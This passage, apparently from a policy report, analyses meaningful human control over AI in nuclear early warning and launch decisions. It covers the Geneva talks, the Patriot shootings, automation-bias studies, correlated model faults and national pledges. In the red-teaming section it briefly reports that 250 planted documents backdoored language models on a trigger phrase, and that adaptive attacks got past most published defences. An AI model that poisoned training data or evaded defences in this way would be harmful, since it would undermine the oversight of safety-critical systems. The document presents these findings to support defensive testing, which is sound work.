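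This is a small step forward, because the group's previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Campaigners were unimpressed, and one told the Los Angeles Times that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The consensus rule still applies, so any state that dislikes the result in 2028 can block it.

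### Three accounts of control

Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Estonia experiment with Schwartz, and Paul Scharre gave one of the first detailed definitions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They began with the control that soldiers have over existing weapons. A pilot who fires a homing missile cannot steer it afterwards, but few people would say that the missile is out of human control. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components:

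- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its users, so that people can control it effectively.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) on a theory of free will in which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A missile that cannot distinguish a school bus from a troop carrier fails this condition, because its users' reason for sparing the bus makes no difference to what the missile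 does.

The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects. The condition is meant to prevent a responsibility gap. On this account, pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

The Pentagon avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Since 2012 its directive on autonomy in weapons has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained this choice in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, arguing that someone could control every function of a weapon and still exercise very little judgement if he approved its recommendations by reflex. This is a good point, and it applies to presidents as well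 as weapons operators. The weakness of the wording is "appropriate", which lets the level of judgement vary with the situation but sets no minimum.

### Why nuclear decisions fit badly

The Geneva texts cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Early-warning software does not engage targets, and a person gives the launch order. Even if such rules applied to nuclear weapons, they would therefore not limit how much AI a state could use to inform its leader.

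Automatic retaliation might also fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained the final definition by distinguishing a class of targets, within which the system makes its own choice, from a specific group of targets chosen by military personnel. He implied that a system limited to such a group may fall outside the definition. If so, a machine that fired only at silos and bases that planners had picked in peacetime might not count as an autonomous weapon.

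Several of the proposed safeguards would also make little sense for nuclear warning. The 2025 draft would limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and against how many targets, and would let people deactivate it in time. A warning system has to watch the whole world continuously, and switching it off in a crisis would leave the country unable to detect an attack. Switching it off after a launch would be too late, because nobody can recall missiles fired on its advice.

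A soldier using an autonomous weapon mainly has to know whether its targets are lawful, but a president who receives a missile warning must first establish whether an attack is happening at all. If she wrongly concludes that it is, she may start a war believing she is defending her country. Lawyers call this putative self-defence, and they have not settled whether such an honest mistake could justify the use of force.

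The Geneva debate about indirect control does apply to nuclear decisions. In 2025 the chair asked whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. People exercise much of their control over nuclear decisions this way, because staff write the options and engineers set the warning thresholds long before a crisis.

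### Extending the doctrine to advice

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, adapt the doctrine of meaningful human control to decision-support systems, with nuclear early warning as one of their two main examples. They want a person in the process to catch the machine's failures, to be accountable, and to act as a moral agent. A leader who formally decides can always take the blame, but she can catch the machine's failures only if she has the means and the time to look for them.

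Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster analysis would give leaders longer to think, because someone must take time to check the output. A system's high average accuracy does not show whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Machine-learning systems also make errors that no human observer would make, as researchers have shown by feeding them deliberately altered inputs. Checking takes even longer when the system's reasoning is opaque. It could therefore take as much time as the software saved, or more.

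They do not estimate how long the checking would take. Officers already check satellite warnings against radar, and software that only delivered each sensor's report sooner would not lengthen that check. The argument is much stronger against software that merges the reports, because officers would have to work back from its conclusion to see what each sensor had detected.

Their other example is Israel's alleged use of target-recommending software in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazine +972 that the number of proposed targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each. Amoroso and colleagues call this shortage of time "induced" because it came from commanders' demands. They contrast it with nuclear warning, where they consider the shortage inherent. But the policy of launch on warning causes part of the nuclear shortage too.

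Amoroso and colleagues model their proposed requirement on the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons. That position did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", although the phrase appears in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference. Under the extended requirement, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's reported detections are true, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. To support this, Amoroso and colleagues want displays designed around human limitations, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches users to be sceptical. They also want some systems to slow people down before the gravest decisions, which a president with a fixed deadline would not have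 time for.

### Six minutes and three options

A hypothetical case shows what these conditions would involve. During a crisis, a president learns that missiles may be on their way, and she has six minutes to decide. A machine-learning system has merged data from satellites, radars and intelligence reports into a single statement, made with 99.5% confidence, that an attack is under way. Below it are three retaliatory strikes, ranked and with estimated deaths for each, but the list does not include waiting.

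The head of the president's strategic forces is on the telephone and recommends the first option. The armed forces have tested the system on simulated attacks and trained its operators, but the president has seen it only once, in a briefing. Nobody on the call knows that the system's designers ranked the strikes by the number of enemy warheads each would destroy.

| Condition | Is it met? | What would meet it |
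|---|---|---|
| **Horowitz and Scharre:** the decision is conscious and informed | Partly. She knows she is deciding, but not what the evidence is | A separate report from each sensor, including those that have detected nothing |
| Enough information to ensure the act is lawful | No. Her case for self-defence depends on a warning she cannot check | Confirmation of the attack, and legal review of every option in peacetime |
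| A tested system and trained users | Partly. The operators are trained but she is not | Regular exercises for the president that include false alarms |
| **Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven:** tracking | No. The ranking ignores most of her reasons | Criteria that she has approved in advance, and waiting as a listed option |
| Tracing | Doubtful. Nobody on the call understands how the system reached its output | A named officer on the call who understands the system and answers for its assessment |
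| **Pentagon:** appropriate levels of human judgment | Unclear, because the formula sets no minimum | A published minimum, such as access to the evidence and a real chance to refuse |
| **Amoroso and colleagues:** she can assess whether the detection is true | No | Independent sensor reports and enough time to compare them |
| She can form a considered judgement of the recommendations | No. She does not know the basis of the ranking | A short statement of the criteria and of what the system left out |
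| She can evaluate the likely effects | Partly. She has estimates of deaths but no account of how the enemy would respond | Peacetime study of each option, with the uncertainties shown |
| She can filter the advice | Formally. She may reject it but has nothing to put in its place | A second adviser who has worked from the original data |

The single confidence figure is the most serious problem. In the earlier calculation for a severe crisis, a satellite alarm alone raised the odds of a real attack to ten to one, or about 91%. Suppose the system then adds an intelligence report that it treats as 20 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. The odds rise to 200 to one, which is the 99.5% on the president's screen. But if the analyst wrote the report because he had heard about the satellite alarm, it adds no new evidence, and the figure should have stayed at 91%. The chance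 of a false alarm is then about one in 11, rather than one in 200. An officer looking at the separate reports might notice the duplication, but the president could not detect it from the single figure, however carefully she considered it.

Tracking fails because the president's reasons go beyond destroying enemy warheads. She also has reasons against all three strikes, including the possibility that the alarm is false and the deaths of people who had no part in the attack, and none of these affects the ranking. The tracking condition is also incomplete, because the designers, the general and the president may have conflicting reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's general formula does not specify whose should prevail. The president's presumably should, because the decision is legally hers.

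The knowledge that tracing requires is scattered among several people. The designers understand the software but did not foresee this crisis. The president knows the world will hold her responsible but does not understand how the software works. The general may know a little of both. Appointing an officer who understands the system would help only if he could question its assessment during the call, since otherwise the government would just have chosen someone to blame.

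A president could do much of this work in peacetime by approving the ranking criteria, studying the options and practising with false alarms. Software could help by showing where the sensors disagree. But she cannot assess a particular warning in advance. Amoroso and colleagues' requirement has four parts, so she would have 90 seconds for each if she did nothing else. Better displays would make those seconds more useful, but removing the deadline is probably the only way to meet the requirement in full. That is easier for a country with submarines at sea than for one whose forces might not survive a first strike.

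A president without AI would also fail several of the conditions. In Blair's timetable, officers whose work she cannot check give her a level of confidence, and she chooses from plans that others wrote. Horowitz and Scharre's comparison with existing weapons is a useful caution, because it would be odd to hold software to a standard that human advisers have never met. But it is just as reasonable to conclude that the present procedure gives the president too little control, and that merging the evidence would leave her with less.

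### Is the term too vague to use?

Russia has objected to the term "meaningful human control", arguing that international law does not define it. Kakko notes that Russia also told the Geneva talks in 2021 that the term merely politicises the discussion. Russia does not reject human control itself. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important for complying with the law but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". Turkey stated for the record that the words "control and human judgment" in the final report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. If each state may decide what counts as control, a president's approval of a ranked list could qualify.

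Supporters of the term can answer that the law of war already depends on words without exact definitions. Commanders must avoid "excessive" harm to civilians and take "feasible" precautions, and courts and military manuals have clarified the meaning of those words over many cases. This answer is weaker for nuclear weapons, because no court has reviewed a decision to launch them at a nuclear-armed enemy, and nobody wants a series of such cases to learn from. The term's requirements would have to be set out in advance. The invented case suggests that this is possible, since an official with access to the system could check whether it displays each sensor separately or lists waiting as an option.

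Governments also caused some of the vagueness. Requirements for predictability, traceability and explainability would have given engineers something definite to test, but the text omits them because Russia and other states insisted on changes. Russia is therefore poorly placed to complain that the remaining text is imprecise. Its more consistent position is that existing law is sufficient, which is an objection to new rules however well the term is defined.

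The particular adjective is not essential. Kakko points out that Article 36 itself once offered "sufficient" and "appropriate" as alternatives to "meaningful".

### Could it make the weapons look acceptable?

Kakko argues that meaningful human control might enable the use of autonomous weapons by ensuring that it is legal and moral, and sees this as an advantage. For abolitionists, this adds to the worry that talk of human judgement makes a nuclear strike seem acceptable. Meaningful human control might also make AI in nuclear command seem acceptable. Once a warning system had passed a list of tests, commanders could use the results to justify relying on it, even in circumstances the tests did not cover.

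Defenders can reply that human control is only one requirement. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, so it does not assume that whatever a human chooses is permissible. Abolitionists can also support human control of nuclear weapons without making that assumption.

The conditions for "meaningful human control" are also less convenient for nuclear-armed governments than the phrase itself. Applied strictly, they count against launch on warning, because few leaders could weigh the evidence carefully before having to act. A government that accepted the conditions would have to give its leader more time, which abolitionists would welcome. The worry about legitimacy is most justified when a government adopts the phrase without the conditions, because the public would then hear that a human is in control while the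 president still had six minutes and a ranked list.

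## Can a leader still judge when machines supply the information?

A president with six minutes to decide and a machine's ranked list of recommendations has full legal power to reject them, but she may have no way of knowing when she should. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes the extreme case, in which an automated system turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation and the national leader is the first person to see any of it. Although she is in the loop, everything she knows about the attack comes from the system she is supposed to check.

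No government has announced such a chain, but AI already does some of the work around it. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Admiral Correll of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The command has many duties besides nuclear ones, so this does not prove that AI shapes missile warnings. But it raises the practical question of how the people who receive such analysis would notice an error in it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

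### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some of the best-documented cases of soldiers deferring to a machine come from air defence. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

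The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

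Within days, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted his aircraft. On 2 April, the Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and it wanted operators to have more control. It also explained that such accidents were likely because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to misidentify one. The Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and by the Board's count they stopped eight and probably the ninth. The crews therefore had good reason to doubt any particular alarm, even though the system worked well against real missiles, but their training had prepared them mainly to trust it.

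The officers who handled the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not defer to their screens. They may have been more sceptical than the Patriot crew by temperament or training, but they also had several minutes to consult other sensors and command posts. The Patriot crew had one minute and little information beyond the computer's classification.

### Who defers to a machine?

Accidents show that people sometimes act on a machine's mistakes, but not how often. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or over one's own evidence. To study it, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile ("Bending the Automation Bias Curve", 2024). Participants gave a first answer and could change it after receiving advice, which came from an AI system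 in some versions and a human analyst in others.

In one experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Many people have started using chatbots since then, and some of them may have moved from distrust to overconfidence.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found heavier reliance on AI advice in "Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill" (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of targets, classified each as an enemy or an ally, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their choice in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, although the researchers had shown them the harm a mistaken strike could do to civilians.

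The images were hard to read and participants did not know the robot was guessing, so some deference was reasonable. But they had committed to their own judgement before they saw the robot's, so the result still counts against the popular remedy of making people do this.

In "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial", Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, which they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. The pattern persisted when the researchers paid for correct answers and gave feedback.

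Training does not reliably solve the problem either. In a small trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Doctors who received unaltered advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

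None of these participants commanded nuclear forces, and specialists who work with one system for years may learn its weaknesses, but a president will not have had that experience. Telling her to distrust the machine would not help much, because a true warning may also come through it. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, counts both too little trust and too much as dangers. Pairing a person with a machine does not guarantee a better decision either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks.

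### One model behind two sensors

A sceptical officer still needs something to check the machine against. The two-sensor rule provides it, because infrared satellites and radars seldom fail for the same reason. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000 (an invented figure), independently of the other, both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days, or once every 2,700 years.

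Now suppose that a single AI model processes the data from both sensors, and that on one day in 10,000 a fault in the model makes both seem to detect an attack. Joint false alarms then occur about once every 27 years. Improving how the model handles each sensor's data hardly changes this, as the last column of the table shows.

| | Separate processing | One AI model for both | One AI model that also removes 90% of each sensor's own false alarms |
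|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms from each sensor | 1 day in 1,000 | About 1 day in 900 | About 1 day in 5,000 |
| False alarms from both on the same day | Every 2,700 years | Every 27 years | Every 27 years |

The model in the last column is the most misleading. Engineers who tested one sensor at a time would truthfully report that the model had cut false alarms by four-fifths, even though the alarms most likely to convince a president had become 100 times more frequent.

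The example shows how rare a shared fault would have to be. To match separate processing, it would have to occur on fewer than one day in a million. Engineers would need about three million days without one, or more than 8,000 years, to be 95% confident of that. They could simulate those days quickly, if they trusted the simulation. However, the existing sensors are not perfectly independent, and conventional software can also carry one fault to several screens, as it did in 1979. A false alarm also does not necessarily lead to a launch.

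Saltini and Yanliang Pan, writing in War on the Rocks, propose a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. A ceiling would require designers to look for shared faults, which is valuable in itself, but testing alone could not show that a system stayed below a suitably low ceiling.

Lin thinks that an AI system that merged all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the 1979 alarm as real, because a realistic exercise imitates every sensor. That depends on where the system got its data. A model that used NORAD's processed data would not have helped, but one connected directly to the satellites and radars could have exposed the contradiction between their readings and the alarm.

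The natural safeguard is to keep at least one information channel independent of the shared model. Lin recommends that operators be able to separate AI functions from the rest of a system, so that the operators can carry on if the AI fails. Saltini considers AI most beneficial in narrow tasks with built-in redundancy and oversight.

Buying a second model from another company might not provide much redundancy. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem in conventional software in 1986. They tested 27 programs that students had written separately to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults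 had been independent.

A channel in which people read the raw data would be more independent but slower. If it contradicted the AI, someone would have only minutes to decide which to believe. If the two agreed for years, a budget office might well question the cost of keeping both.

### What reaches the president

Software can mislead a leader by omitting important information, even when everything it reports is accurate. Agahi notes that analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data during a crisis. People or software must therefore filter the data, and a president cannot ask about information if she does not know it was left out.

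Kimball warns that leaders with little time could also receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. The nuclear simulations suggest that a menu that omits the option not to launch could determine the outcome.

The order of a list also influences people. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) gave undecided voters search results about two candidates and changed only the ranking. This shifted the voters' preferences by 20% or more, and many did not notice any bias. A president would at least read all three options, but she would know that a machine had ranked the first one best and that a general probably agreed.

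The staff could include waiting as an option every time and put the case against each option beside it. An unranked list would leave out the machine's recommendation, but it would take longer to read, and someone would still have chosen which options to include.

Shanahan warns that an error in one AI system can enter another as input and grow. His rule that analysts disclose any use of generative AI would help to trace such errors, but the label would show only that someone used AI, not what the AI left out. Lin points out that nuclear staff almost certainly already use AI when a word processor completes their phrases. A literal rule would therefore put the label on nearly every document, which could make it meaningless. A better rule would require analysts to identify the claims that rest on a model's output and that nobody has checked against the original evidence.

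Dissenting analysis goes further, because it gives the president a reason to doubt. Sankaran's program would do this by arguing that an alarm was false. A person could also play devil's advocate, but Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people told to play that part stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. A dissenter also needs independent evidence, because an analyst or program that received only the merged data could question the conclusion but could not discover what the merging had removed.

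### Numbers and explanations

Advisers should still use numbers, even though the 99.5% in the earlier example was misleading because the system had counted the same evidence twice. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A president is better off with a number if she also learns how uncertain it is and what it is based on.

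"What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know" (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better.

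Stating uncertainty helps if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but it may not be in a nuclear attack. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested several methods of estimating confidence and found that they became less reliable as the inputs moved further from the training data. A large missile attack would be about as far from the training data as an input could be. A system that reported its uncertainty accurately might then have to give a range for the chance of an attack so wide that it seemed useless, such as 40% to 99%, but even that would give a president a reason to wait.

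A leader might also ask the system to explain itself. Lin objects that machine learning finds correlations, so the system can describe which patterns led to an alert but not what caused them. Saltini adds that designers face a trade-off because models that people can understand tend to perform worse than complex ones.

The trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding may be smaller for missile warning than for language tasks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements. Missile tracks fit this description because they record speed, altitude and direction. A government could reasonably require a warning model that an officer can follow line by line, even if it is slightly less accurate. The same requirement would not work for summaries of intelligence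 reports, because no simple model writes them well.

An explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when these came with explanations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Showing the president which sensors have detected nothing would probably help her more than giving her a paragraph of reasons.

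### Skills that fade

Each safeguard that relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes assumes that the person could do the job without the machine. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the army had trained crews in routine drills even though supervising an automated system took more expertise, not less. People are also bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and intervening at once when it fails.

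There is some evidence that skills decline after people start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, but the drop came within months.

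Warning officers would be more exposed to this loss of skill than doctors, who see patients every day. No officer has seen a real nuclear attack, and their routine practice with ordinary missile launches would be the first to disappear if software took over the sorting. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would preserve some skill, as would having officers classify a share of real launches unaided. But the president might not take part in the exercises, and officers who joined after the software arrived would have no earlier skill to preserve. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

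### Testing against an enemy

An enemy will look for the system's weaknesses too. Shanahan expects adversaries to fabricate videos of leaders making statements or use language models to spread disinformation that distorts the indicators of an attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) worry in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that someone could corrupt a model's training data and that the model's opacity would hide the damage. Corrupting the data may take little effort. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared, regardless of the models' size. A military system trained on guarded data would be harder to corrupt, unless its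 makers had built it on a commercial model.

Shanahan wants rigorous red teaming, in which testers play the enemy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Su and colleagues want such reviews to cover technical failures of models and threats to information security. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also recommends independent audits and regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use.

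A successful test proves more when the testers have tried harder to make the system fail. "The Attacker Moves Second", a 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, examined 12 published defences for language models. Most had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A red team inside a defence ministry would need the same freedom to adapt, and the authority to stop a system that commanders wanted. It would also have to repeat its tests after each update, since a new version may fail in new ways.

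### What should AI not be allowed to feed?

Testing may not be enough to make some uses of AI safe. Kimball proposes keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and banning AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones during a nuclear war.

A physical gap between the program and the launch system would stop a faulty program from sending a launch order, but a false alert could still mislead the president when an officer reports it by telephone. The ban on machines selecting targets is more relevant to her judgement, because people would still draw up the options she chooses from. It would be hard to apply in borderline cases, since planners already use conventional software to match weapons with targets.

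Lin prefers to judge each use of AI separately. He lists six conditions that make a use less risky, and the more of them a use meets, the more strongly he recommends it. The table applies these conditions to three possible uses.

| Lin's condition | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Merging warning data into one alert | Ranking strikes during a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
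| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Partly, with other kinds of sensors | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Only minutes | Only minutes |
| The output has a clear right answer | Yes | Partly. Nobody has data from a large attack | No |
| The system works without the AI | Yes | If the separate displays remain in use | If staff keep plans written in peacetime |
| Something can limit the harm of a failure | Yes, inspection and spare parts | If the president can afford to wait | Not after a launch |

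The conditions separate maintenance from the other two uses clearly enough. They are less helpful for merging warning data, which partly meets several of them. Lin acknowledges that the conditions have no common scale, so counting them can mislead. Commercial experience and a good backup should not make up for a mistake that could start a nuclear war. It would be safer to let the first condition determine how many of the others an application must meet, and to require all five when the stakes are nuclear.

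Su and colleagues suggest something similar, citing the European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on riskier systems. They also propose a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a promise that technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In a warning system, such a mechanism would help only if the older channel still worked and officers still knew how to read it.

Limits on AI in nuclear systems would also not cover AI in other military systems. In Lin's example, a government lets AI decide when to attack satellites in a conventional war. If the enemy also relies on those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one, even though neither side has used AI in nuclear command.

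### Human staff also filter and mislead

Presidents have always relied on other people to summarise the raw data, and those people have sometimes done it badly. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, but the attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, found in a study declassified in 2005 that the agency had passed on only the intercepted messages that supported the report.

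People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Trusting the computer more might have saved the passengers.

Ford (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that AI support could help a president weigh her options more carefully than she can in the few minutes she has now. Despite his warnings, Shanahan accepts that people will always be highly fallible, so comparing the worst software with an ideal staff would be unfair.

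Human advisers have two advantages over a machine. They make different mistakes, at least when they work separately, whereas a model used across several agencies repeats the same mistake in all of them. A president can also ask an adviser how he knows something, and the adviser has his career and conscience to consider when he answers. The machine's advantage is that investigators can rerun it on the same data and see how its output changes when they alter one report, which nobody could do with the analysts of 1964.

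Most of the proposed safeguards would work whether people or machines filter the information. Johnson would have benefited from seeing the contradictory intercepts, just as a future president would benefit from seeing that one sensor has detected nothing. A government can therefore adopt these safeguards without first settling whether people or machines mislead more often.

### More time

Nearly all these safeguards take more time than the American timetable allows. Comparing two channels, hearing a dissenter and questioning an officer about a model's confidence could easily use up the president's seven minutes. Saltini fears that the pace of AI will turn operators into mere observers of its decisions.

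Kimball and the Arms Control Association want nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would face less risk from a false warning, though he does not say whether the United States should give them up. Su and colleagues think the danger of relying on AI output for launch-on-warning decisions could persuade governments to discuss the policy, but they also observe that states seem more committed to it than before.

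A president can abandon launch on warning without an agreement with the other side or any inspection of it, because doing so protects against her own mistakes whatever the enemy does. But if an attack is real, she may lose the silos and perhaps her life, so the country would need submarines that survive, communications that still reach them and a successor who can give the order. The armed forces would also have to change the launch exercises that Blair criticised.

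More time does not by itself prevent overreliance, since the people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment followed the faulty assistant under no time pressure. An extra hour helps a president most if she can spend it talking to someone with independent evidence, and helps little if every report she receives has passed through the same model. But if she waits until the warheads are due to land, she gains evidence that does not depend on any model, because there will be no explosions if the alarm was false.

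## What have nuclear-armed states promised, and could anyone check it?

A president can wait for better evidence without another government's consent, and a state could adopt most of the other safeguards alone. The promises governments have made to each other are much more general. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said, in some form, that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus" behind them.

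### The pledges compared

The table sorts the main statements by the stages they cover. The quoted words determine how far each one reaches.

| Statement | What people are to control | Stages covered | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Deciding | No |
| United States, United Kingdom and France, joint paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Informing and executing, with a human decision implied | No |
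| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing | It is US law, but only states a policy |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Deciding | No |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Names no stage | No |
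| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Deciding | No |
| United States, report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use | Informing and executing, with a human decision implied | No |
| Russia, report to the same conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Names no stage | No |

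The Biden-Xi statement is the only one that two rival nuclear powers made together, and it is also one of the narrowest. The earlier example, in which the president has six minutes, one merged alert and three ranked strikes, would fully satisfy it because she makes the decision. Perimeter would arguably satisfy it too, since an officer in the bunker still had to choose. Lowther and McGiffin could even claim that their system complied, because the president would approve each response in peacetime and the statement does not say that a person must decide after the warning arrives.

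The 2022 joint paper goes further because it covers the information a leader receives. Its weak point is the word "critical", because each government decides for itself which actions are critical and could classify the merging of sensor data as routine processing. The paper also promises human "involvement", a term that covers even an analyst who forwards a merged alert without being able to check it.

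American wording has changed since then. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop only for *critical* actions. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promises one "in all cases" and no longer mentions critical actions. The new promise could be broader, because it has no exception for minor steps, or weaker, if a single person at each stage is enough. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop", as the Arms Control Association quotes it, does not settle this, because it describes an operator who selects and authorises targets, and using software to draft an assessment involves no target selection.

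Both American versions apply to starting and ending nuclear use, which the other pledges do not mention separately. They are less clear about strikes in between. A third or fourth strike in a war already under way arguably neither starts nor ends nuclear use, and Chris McGuire expected people to delegate decisions to machines at this stage.

China's white paper says people must bear "ultimate responsibility", but a leader can bear responsibility for a decision she had no real means of judging. The British strategy makes its promise "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it does not rule out such use. Russia's sentence could cover every stage or hardly any.

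Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" of decisions on nuclear use and endorsed the document from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which repeats the wording about informing and executing those decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025), 60 countries signed that document, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France but not Russia or China, the other two permanent members of the Security Council.

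The Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise about who would decide to use them would amount to an admission. North Korea's 2022 law gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, but it also calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. Both countries spoke about nuclear weapons at the UN in October 2025. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial machine-made record, shows their delegates explaining their votes on several other proposals without mentioning the one on AI in nuclear command.

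### Promises and law
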